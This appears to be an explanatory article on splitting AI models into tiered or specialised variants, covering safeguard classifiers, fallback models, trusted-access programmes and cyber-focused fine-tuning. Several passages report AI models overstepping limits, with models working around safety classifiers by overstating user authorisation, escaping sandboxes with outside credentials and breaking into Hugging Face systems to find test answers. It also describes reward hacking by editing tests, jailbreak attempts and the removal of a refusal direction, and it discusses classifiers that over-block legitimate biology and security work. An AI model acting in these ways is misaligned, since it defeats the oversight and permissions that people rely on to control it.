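# Splitting an AI model into tiered or specialised variants, compared with releasing one general-purpose model

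## What model variants are and what they share

A model variant is a version of an AI model that its developer releases or tests under a separate name or separate conditions. Companies that make large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now tend to sell several variants at once. In late 2026, Anthropic offered a single trained model as Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards, for vetted specialists. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered GPT-6.2 Astra for difficult projects, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work, and GPT-6 Cyber for approved security teams. The alternative is to release one general-purpose model to everyone on the same terms.

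The names of two variants don't reliably show how much they have in common. Fable and Mythos sound like different products but run on the same model, while Astra and Sol have the same version number and may or may not have a common origin. The degree of sharing matters for safety because a fault in something two variants share affects both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason, and this risk means that having several components gives less protection than it would if they failed independently.

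### How a model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights, which are numbers learned in training, determine how it calculates these probabilities.

Most of the learning happens in pretraining. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, and a program adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The program does this by lowering the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This formula applies in the same way to all text, whether it is about chemistry or cooking, attacking a computer or defending it. The model learns whatever helps it predict the text and stores it all in one set of weights.

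The developer chooses the text. Developers publish some of these choices in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company combined public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, then cleaned and filtered the mix.

A freshly pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions or following instructions. Later training, often called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, and they also set it tasks, score its attempts and strengthen whatever led to high scores. At this stage the model itself also learns to refuse some requests.

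Developers can change a finished model's skills or behaviour by training it on additional material, which they call further training or fine-tuning. The model they start from is the base model. Many researchers use that term only for a model straight out of pretraining, but developers can also build a variant on a finished product. Developers also keep a helpful-only version for internal use, without safety training, so testers can measure what the model can do even on tasks it would otherwise refuse.

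Other protections lie outside the model's weights. A safeguard classifier screens requests or answers and can block or redirect them. Some developers add a fallback, which passes a blocked request to another, usually less capable, model. A router, which chooses the model that answers each request, can similarly send requests to a different model to reduce cost. Because all three are separate programs, a developer can loosen or tighten them for one group of customers without changing the model. A model's trained tendency to refuse is harder to adjust for a single customer, though written instructions placed before every conversation have some effect. Anthropic found that safety instructions of this kind improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests on the claude.ai website.

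### From identical weights to unrelated models

The most closely related variants have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic calls them configurations of one model. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as "the same underlying model" and attributes the gaps between their test scores to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On one test of scientific work the gap is small, 74.6% for Fable against 75.3% for Mythos. The two variants share everything in the weights, including any flaws. Anthropic is inconsistent about which safeguards Mythos keeps. The summary of the 5.1 system card describes them as "more permissive", but a later passage on testing says Mythos has none. Mythos 5.1 does keep its trained refusals, since it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models did.

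Other variants start from one base model and then receive different training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber, is one example. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, for security work, partly so that it would refuse less. Such variants start with the same weights, and how much they come to differ depends on how much further training they receive. A helpful-only version and the public model are related in much the same way, sharing a base but differing in later training.

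In distillation, a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The smaller model may learn from the larger one's finished answers or, where the developer has access to them, from the probabilities it gave to every possible next token. It picks up the larger model's behaviour, which can include mistakes, without needing to copy any weights. Because answers alone are enough, a developer can distil a model without its owner's consent. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic complains of this practice and calls it illicit distillation. As a result, two models from rival companies can be more alike than their makers intended.

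A developer can also pretrain two models separately on different data, for instance by leaving texts on dangerous biology out of one model's training set. The models have no weights in common, but they may still share a design, much of their pretraining data, and the entire later training process, including anything the developer overlooked in it.

Unrelated models share the least. Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon side by side in its benchmark tables, but they come from different companies that train their own weights. Even such models are not fully separate, because any two developers that collect text from the public internet will collect much of the same text.

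This ordering describes the models themselves, but the protections around them can follow a different pattern. Anthropic runs one Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. These models share a vetting procedure regardless of how much their weights have in common, so an impostor who got through it might gain access to more than one of them.

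### The ranges on offer in late 2026

Developers arrange their variants in size tiers and access tiers. A size tier is set by model size and price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation puts Claude Opus 5.5 at half those prices, Sonnet 5.5 at a quarter, and Haiku 5.5 at prices from $0.10 and $0.50, one eightieth of Fable's. An access tier is set by who may use the model. It usually takes the form of trusted access, in which the developer releases a less restricted variant to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Prices help distinguish the two kinds of tier. Mythos 5.2 starts at the same prices as Fable 5.2, so customers who apply for it are seeking permission to use it rather than a lower price.

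OpenAI's range mixes both kinds. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's frontier model and Sol as an efficient model for everyday tasks. Both went to ordinary paying customers, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. GPT-6 Cyber is an access tier, which OpenAI at first limited to some customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for offensive security testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

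| Models | What they share | Who may use them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Identical model, different safeguards | Fable: subscribers and developers. Mythos: vetted security teams and life scientists | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | A brand and a price list; shared weights or distillation unconfirmed | Developers, at listed prices | Anthropic |
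| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | A version number; common base model unconfirmed | Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, and developers | Webtekno |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Base model unconfirmed; its predecessor came from GPT-5.6 Sol | Selected Daybreak Red customers | The Vanguard USA |

Only the Fable and Mythos pair can be placed firmly in the ordering. For the others, a shared brand or version number establishes very little. A customer who uses Astra and Sol to check each other cannot assume that their errors are independent.

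### Reasons to split, and reasons not to

Cost is the most ordinary reason for offering variants. A large model is expensive to run, and many requests are routine. OpenAI reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Anthropic's *Models overview* likewise recommends Opus 5.5 for most customers and Fable 5.2 for demanding reasoning and long tasks. Price per token is an incomplete guide to cost, however. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both cost $8 and $40 per million tokens, yet OpenAI claims that on one test of professional work Astra scored higher at 5% of Fable's cost. That claim deserves some suspicion because OpenAI is comparing its own model with a competitor's, but a model that needs fewer tokens or fewer attempts can cost less to use even if its price per token is the same or higher.

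Some developers release a specialised variant to improve performance in one field. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even where Astra does not refuse. That qualification matters because a general model that refuses half the questions in a test will score badly even if it has the skill to answer them.

The remaining reason is to keep dangerous abilities away from most users while still selling everything else. Anthropic says it developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level abilities more widely, with safeguards in the risky areas. This is difficult because the same skill can help or harm, as when someone finds a flaw in a program and can then either repair it or exploit it. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers block most biology research tasks, which makes the model a poor tool for honest biologists. Loosening the classifiers for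 everyone would help those biologists, but it would also help anonymous users with worse intentions. Access tiers let the developer loosen them only for the biologists, provided it can tell the two groups apart.

One argument for releasing a single general-purpose model is simplicity. Each extra variant adds another set of safeguards to maintain and another choice that customers can get wrong. Anthropic warns in *Claude models explained* that a team starting with a smaller model may struggle to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the team's own setup. It adds that more capable models often get most tasks right in fewer turns.

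Because pretraining puts everything into one set of weights, learning in one field can also improve work in another. Finding security holes requires understanding code, for example, and planning a laboratory experiment requires statistics. Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 in several distant areas at once: from 32.4% to 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, from 44.8% to 73.4% on reading charts, and from 27.6% to 64.9% on a robotics simulation that Anthropic ran internally. These gains could come from transfer between fields, but Anthropic may equally have trained for each area separately, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

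With a single model, testers also have only one thing to test. The 5.1 generation had two configurations, so Anthropic had to decide whether to run each evaluation on Mythos, to measure the underlying ability, or on Fable, to measure what the public receives. Readers then have to work out which results also apply to the other configuration. Each further variant with its own weights makes this harder.

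### Misuse and misaligned behaviour

When developers discuss the safety of variants, they consider two dangers, misuse and misaligned behaviour. Misuse means a person deliberately using the model to cause harm, such as by building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. In misaligned behaviour, the model itself acts against its instructions or beyond what anyone authorised, without a malicious user being involved.

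Developers track misuse largely through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will require stronger protections. Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, up from "High", according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. These ratings cover what a person could do with the model's help, but not what the model does unprompted.

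Anthropic found rare cases of misaligned behaviour while monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. The model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. For the next generation, the company built more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39%. Most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. The improvement is also hard to take at face value, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely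 than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated.

An access tier limits misuse by controlling who can use the model, but it does much less about misaligned behaviour. Even a scrupulous security team uses the same Mythos weights as everyone else on the programme, with the same tendency, however strong or weak, to step outside a sandbox. Fable's classifiers may catch this behaviour if it involves a blocked subject, but Anthropic designed them to stop bad actors.

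The two dangers overlap. A model that too readily believes a stranger's claim to be authorised makes misuse easier, and Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more prone to this than Opus 5. Loosening a protection against misuse can also expose misaligned behaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with their refusals of cybersecurity tasks reduced, as is normal when measuring ability. According to Business Standard, the models found vulnerabilities, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to the test.

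## One model released under different safeguards

Suppose a security engineer needs to convince her managers that a known flaw in the company's web server is dangerous. She asks Claude to write a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. A criminal might send an identical request. How the request is handled depends on whether she is using Fable or, as a vetted customer, Mythos.

### The request in Fable

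Safeguard classifiers screen requests before Fable can answer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. They also check for jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade or trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

If the classifiers flag nothing, Fable answers with its full ability. This happened in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions in Anthropic's early data, and the company says Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in those sessions.

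A request for an exploit is flagged, and an older Claude model answers it instead of Fable. Anthropic notifies the user of the switch. At launch, the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8 for every subject. Help Net Security reports that with Fable 5.2, cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. An engineer who has selected Fable 5.2 may therefore be reading an answer from Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, Le Goff advises anyone comparing models to check the model name whenever the interface signals a switch.

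Anthropic prefers fallback to a refusal because Opus 4.8 is a capable model and a harmless user still gets a useful reply. But fallback protects the public only to the extent that the older model is weak. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 captured 10.75 capability flags and Opus 4.8 captured 5.56, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 4.44. An attacker who falls back to Opus 4.8 therefore gets a model that scores about half as high as Mythos 5 but still higher than GPT-5.5 on this test. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, so a harmless user may still get a refusal.

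Anthropic tested the classifiers before launch. Fable made no progress in cybersecurity evaluations with fallback switched off, so that a block ended the attempt, but nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those runs. An outside partner then sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. Participants in a public bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window.

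Soon after the launch, however, researchers found a way round the filters, and the US government's response led Anthropic to suspend both models for part of June, as news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* reports. Fable returned with a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure applies to one known technique and does not indicate how well the classifier will block new ones.

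### The same request in Mythos

If Anthropic has approved the engineer's employer to use Mythos for security work, the classifiers that stopped her request are relaxed, so the request reaches the model. Mythos may still refuse, because it keeps the refusals it learned in training. If it accepts, she gets an exploit from the model Anthropic considers its strongest for this work.

Fable has the same weights as Mythos, so it also had the ability to write that exploit. Anyone who gets a request past Fable's classifiers is in effect using Mythos. The classifiers therefore matter far more than they would around a weaker model, which explains why Anthropic wanted them to be broad.

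Anthropic relaxes different classifiers for different customers. At the June launch it lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for existing security partners. It planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. A biologist in that programme who sent the engineer's request could still expect it to be blocked. "Mythos" therefore refers to several configurations, which may be why descriptions of its safeguards vary.

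Every Claude Enterprise customer can also use Mythos without vetting through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Here Anthropic limits what the model can be used for instead of who can use it. The engineer could use Claude Security to find and fix the flaw, but it would be little help in breaking into the server to demonstrate it.

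### Changes from version 5 to version 5.2

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. According to iTnews, it made the model less useful when it detected someone trying to build a competing frontier AI. Unlike the other safeguards, it worsened Fable's answers without triggering a fallback or notifying the user. ilSoftware's *Claude Fable 5: Anthropic cambia le regole e scatena polemiche* (2026) lists some of the work it covered: infrastructure for training across many machines, chip design for machine learning, and pretraining pipelines for new language models.

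Anthropic had disclosed the measure in the system card, but developers objected strongly. They argued that it obstructed legitimate research, widened the gap between large laboratories and independent groups, and made it impossible to measure the model's real performance. The last complaint is hard to rebut, because a researcher who gets a poor answer from Fable needs to know whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard has interfered. Secrecy also weakens the visible safeguards, because if some interventions never produce a notice, users who see none can't tell whether a safeguard has intervened.

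Anthropic conceded within days that it had underestimated how much transparency was needed. It kept the restriction but now shows users when the safeguard acts. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considers the aim legitimate because the company has good reasons not to want others building frontier models with Fable. When training version 5.2, Anthropic also limited the model's gains in skills such as improving language model architectures. It reports that the model roughly matches Opus 5.5 in those areas. Because this limit is in the weights, it also applies to Mythos, whereas a classifier can be set differently for each customer.

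With version 5.1, released in September, Anthropic began to allow vulnerability discovery in source code at every access level, including the public one. The engineer could now ask Fable to find the flaw, but a request to exploit it would still trigger the classifiers. Anthropic otherwise designed the safeguards to block the same exchanges as before, and it kept Fable 5's biological safeguards.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 had 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The biological safeguards were unchanged, so the 85% fall would make sense if Fable 5 had been stopping many questions that Anthropic never meant it to stop. According to the 5.1 system card, there were fewer such errors than at the launch of Fable 5. Some of the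 fall in cybersecurity interventions may come from the new permission to look for vulnerabilities rather than from better classifiers. Fable 5.1 remained more likely than Opus 5 to trigger interventions because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model that had become better at cyberattacks.

Version 5.2 followed in November with about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. By these figures, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, assuming other categories were negligible. Anthropic also strengthened the protections against distillation, using techniques that it says had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%.

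### What the trigger rates measure

The launch figure of under 5% is a share of sessions, and a session may contain many requests. If each session held 20 requests, and each request had the same independent chance of triggering a classifier, a 5% session rate would mean that about one request in 390 triggered one. In practice, triggers are concentrated among certain users. A biologist might set off the classifiers in most sessions and an accountant in none, so the average rate would be misleading for both.

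News reports differ on what the later 55% figure counts. Help Net Security describes a fall in blocks, and news.at writes that the filters trigger less often. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a fall in "unnecessary" blocks. Le Goff's headline refers to false positives, but his article describes blocks and adds that the figure doesn't give the probability that any particular request will be refused. Anthropic probably counted all blocks, whether or not they were justified.

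A laxer classifier would also block less, so the 55% figure doesn't show on its own that the safeguards improved. The case for an improvement depends on Anthropic's claim that the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those in 5.1.

"Mistaken" is also ambiguous. The 5.1 system card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, the engineer's blocked exploit is not a false positive even though she is harmless, because the classifier is meant to stop exploit-writing whoever asks for it. Better classifiers can eliminate errors about the subject of a request, but they can't do much for people whose legitimate work is on the blocked list.

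### Why most blocked requests are harmless

If harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier will block more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical case, users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| Requests | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
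|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 blocked requests, or about 1%, are harmful. In general, the harmful share of blocked requests is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f), where b is the share of all requests that are harmful, s is the share of harmful requests the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. When b is tiny, this fraction is large only if f is tiny too. In the example, half of the blocked requests would be harmful if the classifier wrongly flagged only about one in 10,000 harmless requests.

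The example also clarifies the dispute over the 55%. If the classifier blocked 55% fewer requests, it would let through about 5,550 more, of which no more than 99 could be harmful. On either reading of the 55%, nearly all the newly allowed requests would be harmless. But letting through even 50 of the 99 harmful requests would defeat the classifier's purpose while barely changing the total number of blocks. Judging whether safeguards have weakened requires testing them with known harmful requests.

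An attacker can get a harmful request past safeguards that block most attempts by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who rephrases a request 100 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent and, worse, a jailbreak that works once may work repeatedly. But an attacker who needs 100 tries leaves a long trail of blocked requests. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak and aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

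For this reason Anthropic monitors patterns across many requests, and with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 it introduced a rule to keep all traffic to those models for 30 days. It promised to log every time a person accesses the data, not to train models on it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. The data also helps the company find harmless requests that its classifiers wrongly block.

### The cost to legitimate users

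Complaints began within hours of the Fable 5 launch. ilSoftware reports that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, triggered the safeguards by using standard cancer terminology. Mowshowitz found that he couldn't ask Fable about its own system card, and he called the range of blocked biology questions sometimes comically broad. The safeguards also hindered defensive security work. Le Goff describes an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 handed over to Opus 4.8 when asked for a plan to harden an application against attack, a request that had little to do with the misuse Anthropic was worried about.

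Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among different models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic will lose business and the blocks won't have made anyone safer.

Another drawback is the 30-day data retention rule. Paying users of earlier Claude models could opt out of retention, an option that iTnews notes is required in regulated industries. Anthropic has since developed a system that automatically monitors prompts and answers stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe are among the companies testing it in a private beta. In the meantime, eligible customers can have zero data retention, while others remain subject to the 30-day rule.

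Anthropic said at launch that it had prioritised releasing the model safely and quickly over making the safeguards precise. It said the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it would narrow them later. The falls reported for versions 5.1 and 5.2 are consistent with that promise.

Mowshowitz offers a stronger defence. He argues that without these safeguards Anthropic would have withheld the model rather than give unrestricted access to Mythos, and users would have had Opus for all of their requests instead of roughly 5% of them. This is a fair reply to users who occasionally lose Fable. It is less comforting to Unutmaz, whose ordinary vocabulary triggers the classifiers, and who may have paid for Fable and received Opus for much of his work. At launch it was also unclear whether Anthropic charged Fable's higher price for answers from Opus 4.8. The argument also doesn't justify the hidden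 safeguard, because users can't choose sensibly between Fable and Opus if Fable's answers get worse without warning.

Public access still has a security benefit that a small partner programme can't match. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), said that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He hoped everyone would be able to use the model on their own code. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers hindered this, and the source-code permission in version 5.1 partly fixed the problem.

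### Trusted access

Trusted access gives the developer some evidence of why a person is asking, which a classifier mostly lacks. The harmless requests that the public classifiers are most likely to misclassify can then go through a channel with looser classifiers.

Anthropic first offered access by invitation, through Project Glasswing. The programme started in April 2026 and gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of security teams and makers of critical software. By June it had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries. Anthropic upgraded them to Mythos 5 and expanded access in consultation with the US government. It later added two application routes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with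 beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two access tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. This tier gives them general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level guardrails that screen cybersecurity requests from the public. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI has trained specifically for security work.

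| Route | What the customer gets | Who can use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program | Mythos with looser cybersecurity safeguards | Vetted security customers | Anthropic |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos with looser life-science safeguards | Vetted life scientists | Anthropic |
| Claude Security | Code scanning and suggested patches, powered by Mythos | Any Claude Enterprise customer | Anthropic |
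| Daybreak Blue | General models without system-level cybersecurity guardrails | Approved defenders | OpenAI |
| Daybreak Red | Models trained for security work | Approved teams doing advanced research or attack testing | OpenAI |

OpenAI verifies customers' identities, monitors their use, limits them to approved purposes and requires legal attestations, which are formal statements that they will keep to the terms. From September 2026 it also required every individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a physical device needed to log in. Without this requirement, a criminal who stole a vetted customer's password could gain that customer's permissions. The key doesn't protect against vetted customers who are themselves dishonest, so monitoring is the main defence against them.

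OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards risk misaligned behaviour as well as misuse, so its advice to Daybreak customers includes restricting and monitoring the model. Customers should run it in a sandbox away from sensitive systems and the open internet, specify which systems it may access, and review its actions. OpenAI encourages those using Codex, its coding tool, to choose a mode that evaluates any action needing elevated permissions before it happens. Most of these measures are recommendations, so the protection depends on how carefully each customer applies them.

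OpenAI tightened controls on its own staff's work with GPT-6 Astra before the model was available to anyone outside the company. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in the unreleased model. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It also put monitors on all uses in which the model could take actions, including training and evaluation. The monitors read Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working, and alert a security team that can interrupt the model.

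The difference between Daybreak Blue and Red shows what a developer can and cannot achieve by changing only the safeguards around a model. Removing safeguards helps with much defensive work, but GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses many requests because of its training. On OpenAI's internal test of advanced security requests, Blue access raised the share that Sol completed from 1.5% to 2.0%. Even if an engineer with Blue access passes every identity check and faces no classifier, the model might still refuse to write an exploit. Reducing those refusals took further training, as with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

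## Training a variant further for one field

To get a model that will do the security work GPT-5.6 Sol refuses, OpenAI has to change the weights. It does this by training the finished model further on a narrower range of material. This training is usually short compared with the original, so the variant keeps most of what the base model learned.

### How further training changes a model

The simplest method is to train the model on requests paired with good answers, such as a crash report and an expert's explanation of the flaw behind it. A program adjusts the model's weights to make each answer more probable. For a request x with answer tokens y₁, …, yₙ, it lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). This is the same calculation as in pretraining, except that the sum includes only the answer's tokens.

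Exploits also suit reinforcement learning, because a computer can check whether they work. The model attempts a task many times inside a test environment. A scoring program might give a reward of 1 if the exploit works and 0 if it fails, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This way, the model can learn techniques that no expert has written down. It can also learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests instead of fixing the program.

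Both methods turn each block of weights W into W + ΔW, where ΔW is the change made by training. Developers can let every number in ΔW vary, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes W and builds ΔW by multiplying two thin matrices. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the first option trains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 (the width of the thin matrices) trains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. In its announcements, OpenAI has described the aims of GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber, but not the training method, examples or rewards it used.

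Adding skill and reducing refusals are separate aims, because a model may be able to do a task and still refuse it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in 13 open chat models. In each model, a single direction in the activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, largely controlled whether it refused. When the researchers removed that direction, the models answered harmful requests and lost little of their general ability.

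Most security tests combine how often a model attempts tasks with how often its attempts succeed. The score is the share of tasks it attempts multiplied by the share of those it solves. A model that attempts 2% of the tasks and solves half of those scores 1%. If further training raises its attempts to 95% and it still solves half of them, its score rises to 47.5%, although it is no better at security.

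### GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI's 2026 series of cyber models began in mid-April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security professionals, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI’s Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026). OpenAI's published comparisons start with the next model in the series, so GPT-5.4-Cyber adds little evidence about the effects of further training.

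GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in two stages. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a preview in May and described the model as "primarily trained to be more permissive". OpenAI did not intend to increase the model's skill significantly and did not expect the preview to beat GPT-5.5 on every test.

One of the company's examples is close to the case of the engineer who needs an exploit for her managers. A user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines or the classifiers block the request. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 builds a deliberately vulnerable server and an exploit that works against it. The user then asks it to run the exploit on a live website, using a harmless command that reports system details. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refuses and offers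 a defensive check instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the attack and tries it on a local copy. GPT-5.5 has already done most of the technically difficult work by writing the exploit, so at the last step the two models differ mainly in which requests they accept.

The full version in June was also meant to be more skilled. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, where the model reproduces known vulnerabilities, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. On SEC-bench Pro, which involves long searches for vulnerabilities in complex software, it scored 69.8% against 63.1%. The largest gain, from 25.95% to 39.5%, was on ExploitGym, where the model has to turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Of the three tests, ExploitGym has the tasks that look most like attacks, and OpenAI did not say how many tasks GPT-5.5 refused, so some of that gain may have come from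 GPT-5.5-Cyber refusing fewer tasks.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber against its base model

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August, allows a closer comparison because the company tested it against GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it is based on. All the results come from OpenAI's own testing, and the company also created some of the tests. One of these, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, produced the most striking figures. It measures the share of requests a model answers when users ask for help with tasks such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together.

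| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing Sol's system-level safeguards changed its completion rate by half a percentage point, while further training changed it by 93 points. The completion rate measures whether the model responds, so an answer can count even if its exploit would fail. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* concludes that the main change was in compliance rather than intelligence. That is a fair reading of the completion rates, but the results of the other tests are more mixed.

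GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. It also beat Sol with Daybreak Blue on an internal test of finding unknown vulnerabilities. In that test, the model receives the current release of an open-source program, produces the most damaging exploit it can, and writes up its findings. The score depends partly on whether the model judges the flaw's severity correctly. OpenAI attributes the improvement to specialised training.

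On a related test, however, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol. In this test, the model searches a program that contains at least one known vulnerability and earns points for serious findings, a working demonstration and a good report. OpenAI believes GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. That matters to customers because a maintainer has to understand a flaw to fix it.

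The extra training also did not help on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. ExploitBench is harder than ExploitGym because the model has less information about the flaw and more of the browser's defences are switched on. Sol with Daybreak Blue performed best at the standard limit of 300 turns and used fewer tokens. The gap narrowed at 600 turns, but OpenAI did not report that GPT-5.6-Cyber caught up. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, so the shorter limit may have stopped it before it finished.

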